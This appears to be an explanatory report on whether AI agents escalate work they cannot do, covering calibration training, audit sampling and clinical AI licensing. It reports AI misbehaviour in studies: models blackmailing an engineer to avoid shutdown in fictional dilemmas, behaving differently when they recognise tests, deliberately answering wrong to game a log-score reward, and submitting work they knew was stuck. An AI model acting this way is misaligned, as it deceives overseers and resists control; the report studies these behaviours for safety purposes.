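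To test whether an agent escalates work it lacks the skill to do, testers need fully specified tasks that a competent person has completed. They can't label these tasks in advance as ones to sign or escalate, because the right choice depends on the agent. For example, a partnership return that is easy for one agent may be too hard for another.

The tester therefore has to measure each agent's success separately, by making it attempt every task with no option to escalate. Hidden tests or experts who don't know what the agent decided must grade the results. The agent also has to attempt each task several times, because it may succeed only some of the time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* found that a trained agent learned which tasks it would fail but not which attempts, a difference that a single run per task can't reveal.

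In another set of runs, the agent can escalate and knows what an error and a review would cost. Suppose it has 200 tasks, an error costs as much as ten reviews, and it failed 40 of the tasks when it had to attempt them all. Signing everything would cost the equivalent of 400 reviews, and escalating everything would cost 200. If the agent escalates 50 tasks, including 30 of the 40 it would fail, the cost is 50 reviews plus 10 errors, or 150. Perfect knowledge of its own limits would bring this down to 40. (For simplicity, this assumes that the agent either always passes or always fails each task, and that reviewers make no mistakes.)

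This is more practical than showing that the agent exceeds a 99% threshold on each task, which takes about 300 flawless runs per task by the rule of three.

Barkan and colleagues came closest to this design with their programming contracts, because they tested separately which tasks each model could do. A model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would have earned 50 cents per contract on average. *AwarenessBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for factual knowledge. It compares a model's judgment of whether it knows enough to answer a question with its actual answers, using five samples per question.

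The existing evidence on whether agents escalate work they lack the skill to do is discouraging. In Kaddour and colleagues' study of complete coding tasks, 62% of the models' estimates for failed work put the chance of success at 70% or more. If the models had signed off on work at or above 70% and escalated the rest, they would have escalated only 38% of their failures (the recall). The models in both studies are at least several months old, and no comparable published results cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

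### When the agent recognises a test

All these results could mislead if agents behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent might ask more questions than it would at work, because it expects the tester to have planted a problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may instead behave badly in a simulation because its actions have no real consequences.

Models sometimes recognise tests. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a particular web-research benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one safety evaluation. The 9% figure is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a model's behaviour matched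 its developer's intentions, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 39% of those where it didn't. But the suspicion may not have caused the caution, since an obviously dangerous request both looks like a test and gives a model reason to be careful. In one case, the model reasoned that the test might call for a refusal, but still carried out the instruction. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign that it suspected a test, though summaries can leave things out.

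Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects its behavior by adding or removing that suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing it in the written reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress remarks about being evaluated, it became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. The effect therefore seems to vary between models and situations.

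These studies measured unsafe or dishonest behaviour, not escalation, so nobody yet knows how far test recognition inflates scores like those on HiL-Bench. A deployer can check for this inflation by comparing how often its agent escalates test cases and similar cases at work. If the agent escalates far less often at work, its test score is a poor guide to how many cases it misses there.

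## Training agents to escalate

An agent may rarely escalate because its training rewarded guessing. Developers train and test language models largely on questions with known answers. A right answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a chance p of being right therefore averages p points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score, however small p is.

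### Making a wrong answer cost something

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models keep making up facts. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper also examines ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On those benchmarks, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

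Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 9 |
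|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4 |

(For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although Kalai and colleagues print 2.)

The formula is the cost rule in different units. For the accounting firm, signing a correct return saves a $50 review. Signing a wrong one costs a net $4,950 ($5,000 minus the $50 saved), which is 99 times the saving. The formula gives the same ratio, since the firm's threshold is 99% and 0.99/0.01 is 99.

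Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, because a few special tests for made-up facts can't offset the many that reward guessing. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test whether new scoring would change how developers' models behave. Wang and colleagues found that telling existing models about the penalty hardly made them abstain more often, even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points. The penalty is more likely to work if it is part of training.

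### Learning from examples

The simplest method is supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. For a tax agent, some examples would end with a signed return and others with a handover note explaining the problem. To decide which returns belong in which group, the developer can run the agent several times on each return that has a known answer and mark for escalation those on which the agent's success rate falls below the threshold.

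Imitation can teach a model the form of a good decision without the judgement behind it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model on worked examples, and it applied the cost rule almost perfectly when it had an accuracy figure but made one up when it didn't.

Training examples seem to work better if they include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

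This is only indirect evidence about escalation, because blackmail is very different from a doubtful tax return. It still suggests that a training example should give the agent's reason for escalating, such as two prescriptions that conflict with no doctor's note explaining the change.

### Learning from penalties

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software gives the result a score called the reward, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. To teach escalation this way, a developer needs tasks with a reliable grader and an option to escalate that earns a reward of 0. The developer doesn't have to label in advance which cases to escalate, because the agent learns this from its own rewards.

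If the penalty never changes, the agent learns one fixed level of caution. A developer can instead vary the threshold from task to task and state it each time, so the agent learns to adjust. Kalai and colleagues call the goal "behavioral calibration", meaning that the agent answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise abstains. A tester can check this by comparing error rates at different thresholds.

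High penalties make the training signal noisy. Suppose the accounting agent gains 1 point for each correct return it signs and loses 99 for each wrong one, and it averages two errors per 1,000 returns. A batch of 1,000 with one error scores 900 and a batch with three scores 700, although the agent may not have changed. The developer therefore needs many returns to tell improvement from luck.

An agent can also learn to escalate everything. With a 99% threshold, that is the best policy for an agent that is right 98% of the time but can't tell its good returns from its bad ones. But once the agent stops signing, it no longer gets the scores that could teach it which returns were safe. A developer can avoid this by making the agent complete every training return and grading the work even when the agent escalates. This does no harm in training because no client relies on the result.

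### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of teaching an agent when to stop, a developer can reward it for stating its chance of being right accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward combines a point for a right answer with a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as:

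p² − (p − q)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100%.

Other scoring rules can backfire. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the problem with the logarithmic score, which also favours accurate confidence but has no limit on its penalty. With that score in the reward, a model that honestly reports its confidence earns less than zero on average whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. A wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns zero, so on hard questions the model earns more by being wrong on purpose. When Damani and colleagues tried this version, accuracy fell to zero.

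Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge.

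| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

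The model rewarded only for right answers was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed certainty every time. Its confidence was useless for choosing which cases to escalate. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Discrimination improved less, to an AUROC of 0.69. A deployer could set a threshold on these estimates, but many errors would still get through. The experiment used short questions, and an agent's confidence in a finished tax return may be harder to train.

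Unlike a fixed penalty for errors, this method builds no threshold into the reward, so a deployer can set one in ordinary software and change it without retraining the agent.

### Rewarding useful questions

An agent that lacks a fact should often ask for it before giving up the whole case. Elfeki and colleagues trained agents to do this using HiL-Bench, whose tasks have gaps that the agent can fill only by asking. The agent earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found.

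The open-weight model Qwen3 32B was trained on 120 tasks, separately for databases and code, and tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. After training, it asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and solved more tasks, although it was not rewarded for solving them. The model trained only on database tasks also improved at asking questions about code, and vice versa.

This is one of the most encouraging training results of 2026, but the reward penalizes irrelevant questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point, or 0.55. Asking a question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap (0.1/0.65). An agent could learn to ask five irrelevant questions for every useful one, which may be acceptable to a simulated human but not to a busy accountant. A deployer with few reviewers would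 want a larger penalty.

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the agent also never learned to recognize when no question is needed. The method requires experts in every new field to spend time planting the gaps and recording the answers.

### Labels that go out of date

Whether an agent should escalate a case depends on the agent's ability, which changes with training. Suppose an accounting agent gets 90 of 150 partnership returns wrong, and its developer labels those 90 for escalation. If a new version gets only 15 of the 150 wrong, it is right on at least 75 of the 90 labeled returns. Training it on the old labels would teach it to escalate work it can now do. If an update instead made the agent worse at some returns, the old labels would teach it to sign returns it should now escalate, which is more dangerous.

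Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem during training, because each score comes from the agent's latest attempt. On unfamiliar questions, Damani and colleagues' model did better than the separate confidence model, which learned from a finished model's answers. They suggest their model may have benefited from having to keep adjusting its confidence as it improved, but this is one of three explanations they offer, and they did not test it on its own. The estimates can still go out of date after training ends, for example when tax law changes.

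### Learning to satisfy the grader

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the danger that this reward favours fluent, confident answers over accurate ones. An agent could then learn to sound confident because people prefer answers that do.

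Even the Brier-based reward trains an agent to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Suppose graders accept 99% of an agent's tax returns, but only 96% are correct because the graders miss some omitted bank accounts. The agent gets the highest expected reward by stating 99% confidence. A firm with a 99% threshold would then sign returns with a 4% error rate, four times what it intended. To prevent this, graders need evidence that the agent didn't have, such as the bank's records.

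Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem when they used a reward model to choose training examples. The result was even worse than the 15% they got by filtering out bad behaviour. They think the reward model was bad at assessing how an AI should act in these dilemmas.

### Training that doesn't carry over

An agent may learn to escalate only in the situations it trained on. The model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA questions and 0.21 on the other sets of questions. The 0.21 was half the error it had before training, but confidence estimates with that much error would be a poor basis for a strict threshold.

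*Teaching Claude Why* shows how a good test score can hide this problem. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but did not improve results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. As Kutasov and colleagues point out, such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

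Training that was less similar to the test worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the test to roughly 1%, about the same as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles.

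Developers could similarly train a tax agent to advise accountants on which returns to refer to a specialist, then test whether it escalates the difficult returns it handles itself. *Teaching Claude Why* gives reason to try this but doesn't show that it would work.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The transfer between database and code tasks in HiL-Bench is more encouraging, but both kinds of task had the same types of gap and the same simulated human. A firm that moves its agent from individual returns to trusts should therefore retest the agent's escalation.

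### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how it differs from a human. Its standards include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, being honest about its confidence and mistakes, and knowing the limits of its expertise and handling them responsibly. This is close to the professional rules for lawyers and dentists. The document also says that during long tasks, Claude should weigh the delay from waiting for a human, and be most willing to pause just before an action that could be destructive.

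In the October version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave incorrect medication doses as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task, and suggested expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm. It also told models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, the opposite of what most benchmarks reward.

A year later, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Two of them, honesty and care, bear on sign-off. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new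 examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. That is a serious weakness for escalation, which mostly matters when the right choice isn't obvious.

Models don't always meet the aims stated in these documents. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters.

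Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model tested in HiL-Bench that said outright when a task was infeasible. Yet in 45% of what Elfeki and colleagues classed as its alignment failures, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted work anyway. GPT-5.4-Pro, tested before OpenAI revised the Spec, resolved only 23% of the gaps in database questions and 31% of those in code.

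## Auditing sign-offs and granting or withdrawing authority

An agent that has learned to escalate will still sign off on some cases it should have escalated, and its deployer may never find out. A person reviews every case the agent escalates, so they notice a needless escalation when they find nothing wrong. Nobody reviews the cases it signs off on, because a sign-off is meant to save that work.

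The accounting firm that escalates all 150 partnership returns can see from its review queue that the agent got 90 of them wrong, so 90 of the 150 escalations were necessary and the agent's precision is 60%. The firm can't calculate recall from the queue, because the 10 missed escalations are among the 4,850 returns that nobody has reopened. Complaints will reveal some of them, but clients are more likely to complain about a refund that is too small than one that is too large.

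### How many signed cases to check

The firm therefore has to check a sample of signed returns. If a share r of them are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n returns includes at least one wrong return is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 1% of returns are wrong, the firm must check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding an error. The agent's actual error rate is about 0.2%, so a sample of 300 will contain no errors about 55% of the time (0.998^300). The firm would need to check about 1,500 returns to have the same 95% chance of finding one. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1%, which is five times the actual rate.

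These numbers hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they miss one in five, the firm needs 373 returns instead of 299.

Checking a fixed percentage of cases is a weak test when there are few cases. In the last phase of Utah's pilot, doctors are due to review 5% to 10% of Doctronic's renewals each month. At the pilot's recent pace of under 70 completed renewals a month, they would review at most seven cases a month and take about three and a half years to review 299.

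### Sampling where errors are likely

The firm can find more errors with the same effort if it samples more heavily from risky groups. Suppose 485 of the signed returns involve rental property or the sale of a business, and these contain 8 of the 10 errors.

| | Signed returns | Errors | Random sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental property or business sale | 485 | 8 | about 30 | 200 |
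| All others | 4,365 | 2 | about 270 | 100 |
| Total | 4,850 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Errors found, on average | | | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Chance of finding none | | | 53% | 1% |

(The chance for the random sample is 53% here, not 55%, because the sample comes from a batch with exactly 10 errors.)

The firm must correct for the weighting when it estimates the overall error rate. Each risky return in the sample stands for about 2.4 signed returns, and each of the others stands for about 44. If reviewers find three errors in the risky group and none in the other, the estimate is about 7 errors in 4,850 returns, or 0.15%. Dividing the 3 errors by the 300 returns sampled would greatly overstate the rate, at 1%. But a single error in the other group would add 44 to the estimated total, so the firm shouldn't cut that part of the sample too far.

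The firm should also run extra checks on returns that only just passed the confidence threshold, new types of work, and anything the agent signs soon after an update. Some of the sample should still be random, because the firm may be wrong about where the risk is. For example, nobody would have known to single out the metformin patients whose kidney damage was missing from their files.

Checking 300 returns at $50 a review costs $15,000. This adds substantially to the $57,500 the firm already pays for reviews and errors, but without these checks the firm would not know how much the errors cost.

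### An audit, step by step

An audit of signed work could follow these steps:

1. When the agent signs a case, the software saves what the agent saw, including any outside records it looked up, since those may change later. It also saves the versions of the model, instructions and tools, the agent's confidence, the threshold and the rule that allowed it to sign.
2. Someone outside the team that runs the agent draws the sample, before anyone knows how the cases turned out.
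3. A qualified reviewer decides each case from the original evidence, without seeing the agent's answer or knowing whether the agent signed. For some cases, the reviewer also gets evidence that the agent lacked, such as bank records or laboratory results. Otherwise the reviewer may repeat the agent's mistake for the same reason.
4. If the reviewer and the agent disagree, a third person settles the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. This person also receives some cases on which they agreed, which Doctronic's second doctor did not.
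5. The auditor counts missed and needless escalations separately, for each type of case. A third count covers cases in which the agent broke a rule but happened to be right, such as a renewal without the required kidney test.
6. The deployer follows up on what happened to the client or patient. Hospital admissions, corrected tax returns and reversed code changes can reveal errors that every reviewer missed.
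7. After each update, the deployer runs the old and new versions on the same saved cases and has people examine those where the answers differ. It then samples signed work more heavily for a while.

Outcomes can take years to appear and are sometimes misleading evidence. A patient can have a stroke after a sound prescription renewal, and the IRS generally has three years to question a tax return. The deployer may have replaced the model several times by then, so blind review has to provide most of the early evidence.

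The retest matters because an audit applies only to the version that did the work. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA called for a full review every year of the AI tools that insurers use to review treatment, and an audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. The FDA lets medical device makers agree some updates with it in advance through "predetermined change control plans", and the law firm McGuireWoods advises developers to follow the agency's rules on them. These plans suit updates whose effects a developer can describe beforehand, which is harder when a new language model replaces the old one.

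### What medicine and accounting have learned about checking

Radiologists have long checked samples of one another's work. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who reads a new scan also scores a colleague's report on the patient's previous scan. Reviewers have typically disagreed with about 3% of reports.

Reviewers who can't see the first report disagree with it far more often. In a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital, Abujudeh and colleagues asked experienced radiologists to reread CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The radiologists had major disagreements with a colleague's reading in 26% of cases, and with their own earlier reading in 32%. These scans are harder than many that RADPEER covers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that seeing the first answer makes reviewers more likely to accept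 it. The study also shows why an audit needs someone to settle disagreements, since the second reader is often no more reliable than the first.

American accounting firms used to inspect one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report around the time that Enron, one of Andersen's audit clients, collapsed. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms instead. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least once every three years. It selects most of the audits it examines based on risk and some at random.

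In its 2024 inspections, the board found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. That figure overstates the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones. Inspectors judge whether the auditor did the work that the opinion required, so the figure also doesn't mean that 39% of the accounts were wrong.

An agent's deployer can learn from both systems. Blind review is better at finding wrong answers, while inspectors who examine the file can find right answers that the agent had no good reason to give. Independence matters in either case, because a company that audits its own agent has a reason to find few errors.

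### Logging and oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. Systems it classes as "high-risk", which include many medical devices and AI that judges whether people qualify for credit, must record events automatically. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let those people understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a serious risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

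These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. An agent that prepares tax returns for an accounting firm, or reviews ordinary code, would probably not count as high-risk.

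Six months is a short time to keep evidence of a sign-off. American auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. A tax firm that deleted its agent's logs after six months could not examine them if the tax authority questioned a return two years later.

The Act also doesn't require anyone to review a random sample of signed cases. Complete logs make an audit possible, but a deployer could keep them without ever reading them.

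### Authority for a defined function

A regulator or hospital can use audit results to decide what an agent may sign. The AMA published a framework for this on 13 October 2026, separate from its proposals on liability. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) quotes the framework's principle: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that four questions guide the framework, covering which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

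The AMA uses the word "licensure" but defines it narrowly in a footnote, as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity". It doesn't mean a licence to practise medicine. In November, the organisation adopted a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician, which it announced in AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

Hospitals already grant authority to doctors in a similar way. A medical licence allows a surgeon to practise, but the hospital decides which operations she may perform there. It looks at her training and results for each kind of operation, watches her early cases and reviews the permission every few years.

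The best argument for granting authority one task at a time is that competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. An agent that has safely renewed thousands of blood pressure prescriptions has not shown that it can diagnose the cause of a headache. A narrow permission also gives auditors something definite to check. The main drawback is that gathering separate evidence for each new function takes time, and rare conditions may never produce enough cases.

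The AMA's framework is not binding, and a principle that authority requires evidence does not specify how much evidence is needed. A state would still have to choose an error rate, a sample size and the groups to test separately.

### A licence for a company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, wants states to license companies instead. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new type of health care provider, a company that treats patients through AI. At the highest licence level, the AI could diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case.

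Nonalgorithmic describes the version of 25 September. A new company receives a two-year provisional licence. It gets a full licence when its performance at least matches that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state has 90 days to decide on an application. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, including Iowa's *House Study Bill 766*, but neither state passed one. ALEC, a group through which conservative state legislators share model laws, has also posted the bill on its website as a draft for debate, titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

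The Cicero Institute argues in its summary of the bill that delay also does harm, because patients can wait months for a specialist and some already use unsupervised consumer apps. Licensed companies would have to carry malpractice insurance, report their performance every year and watch for "model drift", a change in how well the AI works over time. The deadline would stop officials from blocking a useful service by never answering.

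This is a serious argument, especially for people who have no doctor. Licensing the company also gives an injured patient someone to sue. The August version of the bill counts a failure to escalate care as an adverse event if it causes death, serious harm or a serious risk of harm. But a company can report only the missed escalations it finds, so the duty to report them would achieve little without checks on signed cases.

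The accounting example shows a weakness in the test for a full licence. Courts apply the standard of a reasonably prudent provider to one case at a time, but the bill applies it to a company's overall performance. An agent that did very well with most patients and badly with 3% of them could pass, unless the state required separate results for each group.

The provisional licence is harder to defend. Two years of supervised use could produce better evidence than any laboratory test, but patients bear the risk while the state collects that evidence. If the licence is granted automatically because the state missed a deadline, it may be that no official judged the evidence sufficient to begin. It would be safer if missing the deadline required the state to explain the delay, or allowed the company to start with a human approving every case.

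The bill would also make it hard to narrow what licensed AI may do. A rule that materially restricts the AI's scope would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. In the August version, the board has nine members, four of them clinicians, so any four members could block a restriction. The bill would cap the damages that sandbox companies, which hold provisional licences, could owe for harm such as pain and suffering. The doctor each company names as medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's decisions.

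Nonalgorithmic objects that a state can examine a doctor, discipline her and ask her to explain a choice, but the bill would license a company while protecting the one doctor involved. The bill's supporters suspect doctors of protecting their own incomes, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the damages cap and the two-thirds rule serve the financial interests of AI companies. AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reports in *Healthcare workers warn* that nurses and doctors also fear weaker protection for patients.

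### Is there an exam for AI?

Licensing doctors works partly because states agree on what a new doctor must know. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, traces this agreement to the Flexner Report of 1910, which showed how much medical schools varied in quality. National bodies now set fairly uniform requirements that states rely on when they issue licences. No comparable standard exists for AI, so a state that licensed it today would have to create its own.

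Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal for such a standard. An AI would first pass technical tests of defined competencies, like a doctor's board examinations. It would then work under supervision at accredited centres, as in a residency. Its licence would state which services it may provide, to which patients and with how much independence. The proposal combines the language of licensing with the AMA's idea of a defined function.

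An examination is weaker evidence for an AI than for a doctor, because the AI may have trained on the questions and may fail in ways that no doctor would. The supervised period is therefore more valuable than the examination. Another proposal, from Bergman in a Penn LDI discussion, is for Congress to create a federal office, funded by developers' fees, that certifies autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. A national office could gather far more cases than any single state, but a mistake in its standard would affect the whole country.

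### Treating an agent as a product

Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, rejects the comparison between AI agents and clinicians. In JAMA Health Forum on 24 September 2026, he set out six principles for overseeing agents that order tests or change prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the first two are a response to proposals to license agents as if they were clinicians. Sharfstein describes an agent as "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people in a day than any clinician could.

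He wants someone independent to check what companies claim about their agents, and he wants regulators to pay attention to the conditions of use. The same agent for adjusting blood pressure drugs may be safe when a patient's own doctor recommends it but riskier when anyone can use it without a doctor. Clinicians and professional bodies would therefore help developers define which patients an agent serves, how it works with human clinicians and where access should stop.

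Sharfstein's point about conditions strengthens the case for auditing each deployment. A developer's test results come from particular patients, data and staff. If a clinic has no access to laboratory results, or nobody to answer escalations in the evening, the agent's record elsewhere may not reliably predict how well it will perform there.

### Laws that keep the decision with a person

Some legislation gives the agent no authority to decide. California's SB 903 would limit AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supporting work. The legislature passed it in 2026 and sent it to Governor Newsom, with a 30 September deadline to sign or veto it. As Nonalgorithmic explains, an AI could not make treatment decisions, hold therapeutic conversations, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or screen patients unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the work.

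The bill has two exceptions. Under the first, an AI could talk with a patient on its own if the FDA had authorised it for that purpose and it followed federal health privacy law, but it could not make the treatment decision. Under the second, an AI could score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a professional, but it could not use the score to judge the patient's condition or how urgently they needed care.

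Illinois has a law restricting AI in therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* discusses a more selective rule for health insurance, Texas's SB 815. It requires a human to review decisions to refuse cover and lets the state's insurance department audit the algorithms. Singling out refusals is like setting different thresholds for different mistakes, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

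The best argument for these laws is that a person can find out things that are never entered into the software. Sharfstein's example is a counselling agent that may help a patient who uses it in moderation but harm one who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day. Software could count the hours, but a clinician is better placed to find out how that much use affects the patient.

Opponents point to the shortage of clinicians. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, said in August that SB 903 would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools for intake and screening. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes a stronger objection from a JAMA opinion piece, which argued that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care, and that keeping humans involved may make the results worse. The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors using it gives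 this some support, though only on written cases. John Whyte, who heads the AMA, asked Axios whether anyone would really want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency department.

Both sides assume that the human does a real review. A law that requires only a professional's approval could produce thousands of approvals that take a few seconds each, and the agent would in effect be the one signing off. Utah officials tried to prevent this in draft legislation posted on 24 November. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assesses the AI's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it.

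The draft uses this definition to sort clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a provider decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The definition applies the per-task standard to the reviewer, who can't rely on the system's average performance. Officials could enforce it by auditing how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they catch planted errors.

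### When to suspend an agent

An agent that earns authority through evidence should lose it when the evidence no longer supports it. The deployer should write down the conditions for withdrawing authority in advance, because it will be under pressure to find excuses once it depends on the agent.

One condition for suspending an agent can be statistical. Suppose the accounting firm checks 300 randomly chosen signed returns each month and suspends the agent if 3 or more are wrong. At the usual error rate of 0.2%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 2%, the firm would have about a 94% chance of suspending the agent in the first month. If it rose only to 1%, the chance would be about 58%, so a moderate decline could continue for a month or two.

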